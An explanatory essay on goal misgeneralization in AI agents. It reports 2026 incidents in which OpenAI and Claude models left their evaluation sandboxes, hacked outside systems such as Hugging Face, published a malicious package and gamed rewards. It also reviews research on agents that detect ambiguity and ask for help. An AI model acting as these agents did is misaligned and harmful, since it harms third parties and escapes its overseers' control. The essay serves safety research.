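The added training data consisted of conversations, but agents can do harm through their actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers rely on good behaviour carrying over from training situations to real ones and persisting when they add a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns it into an agent.

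The paper cites an experiment in which researchers took a misaligned model and applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks, where it had to act through tools.

Goal ambiguity could explain this. If safety training consists only of chats, a model that aims to behave well only in chats earns the same reward as one that aims to behave well everywhere. Adding chats on other subjects would not distinguish these goals, just as adding CoinRun levels with the coin at the end did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

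The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues are more encouraging, because their model also became less deceptive in an evaluation with tools, although none of the added training had targeted tool use. But the scaffold can still make a large difference. OpenAI measured how often its models compromised the computer systems around them during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a good result with one scaffold can be a poor guide to the same model's behavior with another.

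### Evaluations that were not sealed off

That measurement followed an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. An internal research model was responsible for most of this.

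OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the sandbox was sealed. A service that the agents used to install software had flaws unknown to its developer and OpenAI. Some of the tasks may also have had no solution. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to both training and missing safeguards. While the research model was in training, agents had increasingly learned to tamper with their environments, partly because some tasks were broken. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent altered the underlying system instead and earned a reward for it. OpenAI also found that agents had begun to share data through channels it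 had not provided, and that the more serious exchanges became more frequent as training went on. As for safeguards, the company had not run its usual monitors on these evaluations.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. The training runs began in May and June, so the explanation based on training rests largely on OpenAI's own review.

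OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems, and a later search found a fourth. Here the false assumption was in the prompt, which stated that the model had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

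The models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while maintaining in its written reasoning that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it concluded its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abandon it, but another misconfiguration prevented the run from ending. The model then broke into a third party's system.

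In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed what the prompt told them. By September, it had also come to blame the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, by which it means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It still thinks that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic also found that the research model continued the attack in most reruns, so the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

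### Was this goal misgeneralization?

One can interpret the incidents as goal misgeneralization, though the fit is imperfect. In a properly sealed exercise, an agent cannot harm anyone outside it. The goals "capture the flag" and "capture the flag without harming outsiders" therefore favour the same behaviour in every such exercise, however many there are. With the open connection, the two goals favoured different behaviour, and the models remained highly competent.

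Opus 4.7's main problem may have been missing information. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with changes to the information given to the model. In the original version, the model went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 23% when the system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when a user message prohibited access. So this model respected limits when someone stated them clearly. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on its actions until that evidence was unambiguous.

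OpenAI's case also involves a flawed reward, since some of the cheating had earned reward in training. Its agents' collaboration comes closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the unauthorized messages began as a generalization from that training. The goals "collaborate when you have the tool" and "collaborate whenever it helps" lead to the same behavior as long as the tool is present. But collaborating without the tool also earned reward later in training, so the reward was not correct throughout.

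The agents also took risks that could not raise their scores. Most already had the correct flag but had read online that the grader would check how they obtained it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. This behavior resembles a CoinRun agent running past a coin, although a simpler explanation is that the agents wanted a high score and were wrong about how to get it.

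### More environments can mean more faulty ones

The proof that full coverage works assumes a correct reward in every configuration, which becomes harder to guarantee as the number of environments grows. By spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

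To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model attacked systems outside its sandbox and tampered with its own reward function. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so in any run. The model also behaved worse in situations it had not trained on, so it had learned more than tricks for particular tasks. Adding environments without checking their rewards could therefore make an agent's goals worse.

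Environments with well-chosen rewards can have the opposite effect. Anthropic has built some by taking an ordinary task, making it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. While developing Mythos 5, the company left a few early versions of these environments out of the final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Its alignment tests at the time showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between runs.

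Anthropic later compared the released Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider set of alignment environments. Both came from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning. The company ran all three models through twelve simulated scenarios that tend to provoke biased reasoning, and another model scored the results from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the version trained on the wider set 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the environments out a mistake.

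This is direct evidence that broader training can improve an agent's behaviour in tasks that involve action, but it comes from a single training run of each version. The released model's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the environments may not account for the whole difference. It is unclear how long such gains last. In a separate project, in which Claude devised ways to correct alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

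Both companies are now adding environments based on what went wrong. OpenAI's environments are meant to teach models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents, and to stay within their permissions even after they find someone's credentials. This is like moving the coin after seeing the agent run past it, and it will probably help with these particular failures. But OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

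### When a model can tell a test from real use

Coverage is also less reassuring if a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model behaves as intended whenever it takes its situation for a test and pursues a proxy whenever it doesn't. Let $\delta$ be the share of training episodes that it mistakes for real use, and $\rho$ the share of real episodes that it recognizes as real. If pursuing the proxy loses at most 1 per episode, and $L$ on average in the real episodes, then

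$$\text{average loss in training} \leq \delta, \qquad \text{average loss in deployment} = \rho L.$$

With $\delta = 0.001$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$, the model loses at most 0.001 in training and 0.9 in deployment. The training episodes that the model mistakes for real use are like the rare mazes with the cheese away from the corner. If their share is smaller than the training tolerance $\varepsilon$, the training objective does not rule this model out.

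Training on ten times as many environments would leave $\delta$ unchanged if they all looked equally artificial. A program that searches for high-regret environments would do better only if its simulator could produce scenes that the model treats as real. Any habit that depends on signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company name, has the same effect as deliberate deception.

In the 2026 incidents, by contrast, models took harmful actions after concluding that nothing around them was real. Anthropic suggests that because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Although it was right about that in training, it was wrong when it published the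 malicious package.

Recklessness in simulations should be easier to correct than misbehaviour that appears only in real use, because graders can see it during training and penalize it. Anthropic's newer models do behave better. The company built two scenarios that recreate parts of the incidents and tested a range of models in them. In the first, a model could capture the flag only by going outside the permitted scope. In the second, it could complete coding tasks only by probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. The table shows how often some of the models took a severely harmful action in the first scenario and tried to cross the boundary in the second.

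| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A low rate in one scenario does not guarantee a low rate in the other. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but took a severely harmful action in a third of the flag-capturing runs. The rates depend on an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

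In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed in the flag-capturing scenario, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of the cases where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people or companies it encountered as bots or actors.

These statements may not reveal what caused the behaviour. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the original incident, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Its claims that it was in a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse. If so, getting better at recognising real systems would not by itself make it behave well.

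The models in these scenarios were also right that they were in a simulation. To learn how a model behaves when it believes its surroundings are real, testers need a convincing simulation, which becomes harder to build as models get better at detecting them. One partial solution is to start from records of the real incidents. Anthropic gave other models the transcripts up to a critical moment and asked whether the systems involved were real. On the two transcripts where the original models had mentioned a simulation, Mythos 5.1 correctly identified the systems as real about 65% and 79% of the time, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22% of the time.

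Recognition did not always lead to restraint, and how often Opus 5 held back depended on the transcript. It declined every time to take the next step from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but it almost always went ahead from the point where the internal research model had begun to engage machines near its target. These tests covered only one turn and continued from another model's actions, so neither result shows how often Opus 5 would get into such a situation by itself.

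Another approach is to measure how realistic the tests are. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell a test transcript from one of real use, and examined the effect of giving its automated auditor resources from real deployments. A higher score should mean that fewer tests are recognizable as tests. But it would not show how a model behaves in the kinds of situations the tests leave out. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

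## What can an agent do about ambiguity that training left unresolved?

An agent may meet a situation that its training did not settle, however broad that training was. It would do less harm if it noticed this and held back. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They say a system should detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and consult a person only in those cases.

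They illustrate this with what they call a parable, about a neural network the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network learned to sort pictures by brightness. A better system would have detected that its training pictures showed no Soviet tanks under clouds, and asked for clarification.

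An agent can use "knows what it knows" learning, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. The learner answers when all of them agree and otherwise asks a person. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" lead to the same moves as long as the coin is at the end. When the coin is in the middle, they lead to different moves, and one answer from a person eliminates the wrong hypothesis. If one of the $n$ hypotheses is right and the person's answers are reliable, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most $n-1$ questions and never makes a mistake.

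Taylor and colleagues point out that efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists, and that the guarantee holds only if the set contains a correct hypothesis. An ordinary neural network produces one answer, often with too much confidence, instead of keeping a set of hypotheses.

### Ambiguous situations can look familiar

Detecting ambiguity is different from detecting novelty, which means measuring how much an input differs from those in training. A CoinRun level with a new background colour is novel, but the same moves still serve both goals. A level with a displaced coin hardly looks new, because it contains the same objects as any other level and the coin covers only a few pixels, yet the two goals now require different moves.

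The agent's confidence in its next move isn't a reliable signal of ambiguity either. An agent that has learned to run right may be sure that it should keep running right, even when its training leaves unclear which goal the designers meant. It has learned only one of the candidate goals, and it would have to compare that goal with another to find the ambiguity.

### Treating the reward function as evidence

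*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives rival interpretations of the goal from the reward function itself. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. A robot that takes this function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. The paper's robot instead treats the function as evidence only of what she wants in the environment she had in mind.

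They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by what she truly wants. Let $w$ be a candidate for her true weights on dirt, grass, lava and the target, and $\tilde{w}$ the weights she wrote. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average amount of each terrain on the robot's path when it follows $\tilde{w}$ in training. Then

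$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it saw her function, $\beta$ expresses how good she is at writing reward functions, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ adds up the same exponential over all the functions she could have written.

No path in training crosses lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero whichever function she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde{Z}(w)$. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights were independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change.

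Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1. The direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes eight. Under the reward function as written, lava squares add nothing to this, so the direct route scores −4, the detour scores −8, and a robot that follows the function literally takes the direct route. Now suppose the robot assigns equal probability to extra rewards of −10, 0 and +10 per lava square. These average 0, so a robot that maximizes its average expected reward also drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst candidate, −10, under which the direct route scores −24 and the robot takes the detour.

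They tested this in a gridworld with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It still avoided lava when it received 50 measurements of each square instead of a label, and the engineer had fitted her reward function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the familiar types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to rely on the sorted squares, which made it harder to work out what it didn't know about the reward.

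Another version resembles CoinRun more closely. Two sensors agreed on every square in training, but in the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The training environment didn't show which sensor mattered to the engineer, so the cautious robot went to a target that both recognized.

A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. Its caution also depends on what counts as a score of zero. If staying at the starting point scores zero under every candidate reward function, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay there. The true reward function also has to be among the candidates. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted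 sum of the three would express what the engineer wants.

This robot calculates its route directly from the candidate weights, so it has no separately learned goal that could go wrong. But the method addresses only reward ambiguity, and a neural network trained to be cautious about rewards could still learn a proxy.

### Generating rival goals from new levels

Armstrong and colleagues looked for rival goals in levels without rewards. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, going mostly to the right and receiving no reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. The ACE algorithm compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

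A "prudent" agent then maximizes the average of the two reward functions. Alternatively, the program can show a person two pictures, each typical of a high score under one function, and the person picks the right one, which supplies a single bit of information. In the experiment, the agent then practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps with the chosen function as its reward.

The prudent agent got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 test levels, and the agent given one bit of help got it in 71.70%. The standard agent got it in 59.13%, and the script that moved right at random got it in 55.50%. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

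The agent with help still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on levels with displaced coins, which may explain some of its advantage. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it finds the two functions, so the result is hard to check or build on. However, the paper cites a published method based on the same general idea, DivDis, which trains several predictors and penalizes them for making related predictions on unlabelled data.

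Someone also had to supply levels with displaced coins, since 50 more levels from the original generator would not have separated the two goals. The method still saved work, because nobody had to label the new levels or know that the coin's position mattered. Averaging works best when an agent can satisfy both candidates. If one candidate rewards crossing lava as much as the other penalizes it, the average gives the agent no reason to avoid the lava.

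### Asking an expert

An agent could also leave the ambiguity unresolved and let someone else choose its next move. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels. Whenever this agent asked for help, an expert agent trained on levels with displaced coins chose the action for that step. They didn't subtract the cost of the expert's time from the reward, because that cost differs so much between uses. Instead, they compared methods for deciding when to ask by how often the agent got the coin, with each method asking in the same percentage of steps.

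Five of the methods relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next move. For example, the agent might ask for help when the probability of its preferred action fell below the 20th percentile of the values seen in training. All five did better than giving the agent no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent mostly asked for help when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin on the way.

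The researchers then tried a novelty detector. It barely improved on the first five methods when applied to the raw images. It did better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests for help had no apparent connection with the coin. An agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the novelty detectors and significantly better than the methods based on uncertainty. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the expert early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

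To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask the expert for help. Both did far better than every other method and also beat the expert playing alone. The program that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the first agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay.

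Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all. But an earlier study found a coin detector in a different CoinRun network, so whether the coin is represented may vary between networks or between layers of one network. If training did remove the coin from the agent's representation, the agent lacks the information it needs to notice the ambiguity, and no rule that relies on that representation can recognize a displaced coin.

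*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments and 23 methods. Its agent also decides when to take back control, and it never interacts with the expert during training. Each step under the expert's control subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward per step from the agent's total reward, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, an agent that hands over the whole task gets a total reward of about zero.

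Choosing a method before deployment is difficult because neither the expert nor the new tasks are available yet. Danesh and colleagues simulate both. The trained agent plays the expert on its own training tasks, and a copy that trained on only a few tasks plays the beginner. This helped them choose between methods, but it requires some idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a program trained on the test tasks.

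### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that asks for help only after it has gone wrong may be too late, as with the last tree in the Tree Gridworld. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. The agent can't solve this problem by trial and error, but it can ask a mentor who knows the answer.

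Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent with access to a mentor must, in general, keep asking for help at a steady rate. Otherwise, in the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

The agent can gradually stop asking under two further assumptions. It must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must be simple enough to learn from. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

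$$\left|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\right| \;\leq\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

Following advice from a similar situation $s'$ is therefore almost as safe as asking again, and $L$ limits how fast the risk grows with the distance between the two situations.

The 2025 algorithm first predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If even this one is too different, the agent asks. Otherwise it usually acts alone, with an occasional question at random to improve its predictions. Plaut and colleagues prove that over $T$ steps, both the number of questions and the total shortfall from the mentor's reward grow roughly in proportion to

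$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore become negligible per step as $T$ grows.

With many dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls very slowly. Ignoring constant factors, that share is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps with $n$ dimensions. Over a million steps, it is about 3% with one dimension and 53% with ten. Reaching 1% with ten dimensions would take $10^{44}$ steps. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they expect that starting with a set of recorded examples would improve these numbers considerably.

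The guarantee assumes that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. If similarity means having similar pixels, this assumption fails when the coin is moved, because the level still looks much like an ordinary one but "keep going right" no longer applies. The guarantee holds only if the agent's measure of distance treats the two levels as far apart. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like requiring a perfect novelty detector, which nobody has.

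### Describing the goal in words

A richer description of the goal might leave the agent with less to ask about. A reward is a single number that can fit several tasks, whereas the instruction "get the coin, wherever it is" rules out running past the coin. Designers can give a policy the instruction along with its observations, and train it on many instructions.

A small agent, however, learns what words mean from the same training. If the word "coin" appears only in levels with the coin at the end, the agent may learn that "coin" means the end of the level. To prevent this, designers would still have to include levels where "get the coin" and "go to the end" require different behaviour.

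A pretrained language model has already learned from other data what words like "cheese" mean. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to supervise a mouse in the maze where the cheese stays within an upper-right region during training. They paused training after two-thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 a sample of the mouse's runs, and asked how the learned behaviour might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.

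In one published answer, placing the cheese anywhere in the maze was one of eight suggestions, along with moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers followed up only this suggestion, which they knew to be relevant. They recorded 158 runs of the mouse in such mazes, formed 1,800 pairs from them, and asked GPT-4 which run in each pair was better. GPT-4 picked the second run somewhat more often because of its position, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes.

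This mouse did better than one trained on the ordinary reward when the region's size was 2 to 7 or 9, and about equally well at 8 and 10. At size 1 it did no better. The cheese was always in the same corner during training, so the mouse could never go to the corner and miss the cheese, and the reward model's penalty for doing so never applied.

GPT-4 could supervise the task without being good at it. It solved only 10% of the mazes, all with the cheese at most three moves away, but in 77% of cases it correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese. Half the routes did, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

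### How much does an agent need to know to be careful?

A common objection to all of these methods is that each needs either a list of candidate goals that includes the intended one or a detector that works in situations unlike those it was built on. If designers could rely on having either, they would have solved much of the original problem. The engineer's robot needs the right features, ACE has to generate the coin as a candidate goal, and the mentor's student needs the right measure of distance. GPT-4's help depends on what it learned from text.

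An agent needs to know less to be cautious than to act correctly. Suppose its candidate goals are "go to the end" and "go to the yellow thing", while its designers want coins of any colour. Neither goal is right, but they lead to different actions when a yellow coin lies in the middle of the level, which is enough reason for the agent to ask. Similarly, the robot avoids the lava without knowing that lava is dangerous.

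This reply holds only if the candidate goals don't all make the same mistake. If the candidates were "go to the end" and "go as far right as possible", the agent would go past the coin without asking a question, because both goals favor doing so.

Caution also depends on having a safe option. A robot in a gridworld can stand still while it waits for an answer, but a car on a freeway can't simply stop, and in "Heaven or Hell" every action is final. Designers have to provide a safe fallback or a mentor who answers in time, which requires some knowledge of what could go wrong.

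Asking too many questions can also be a problem, because a supervisor who has answered fifty needless ones may not look closely at the next. Suppose one situation in a thousand is ambiguous, and a detector catches 99% of the ambiguous situations but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. If the agent asks a question whenever the detector flags a situation, it will ask roughly 51 questions per thousand situations, and only one of them will be necessary.
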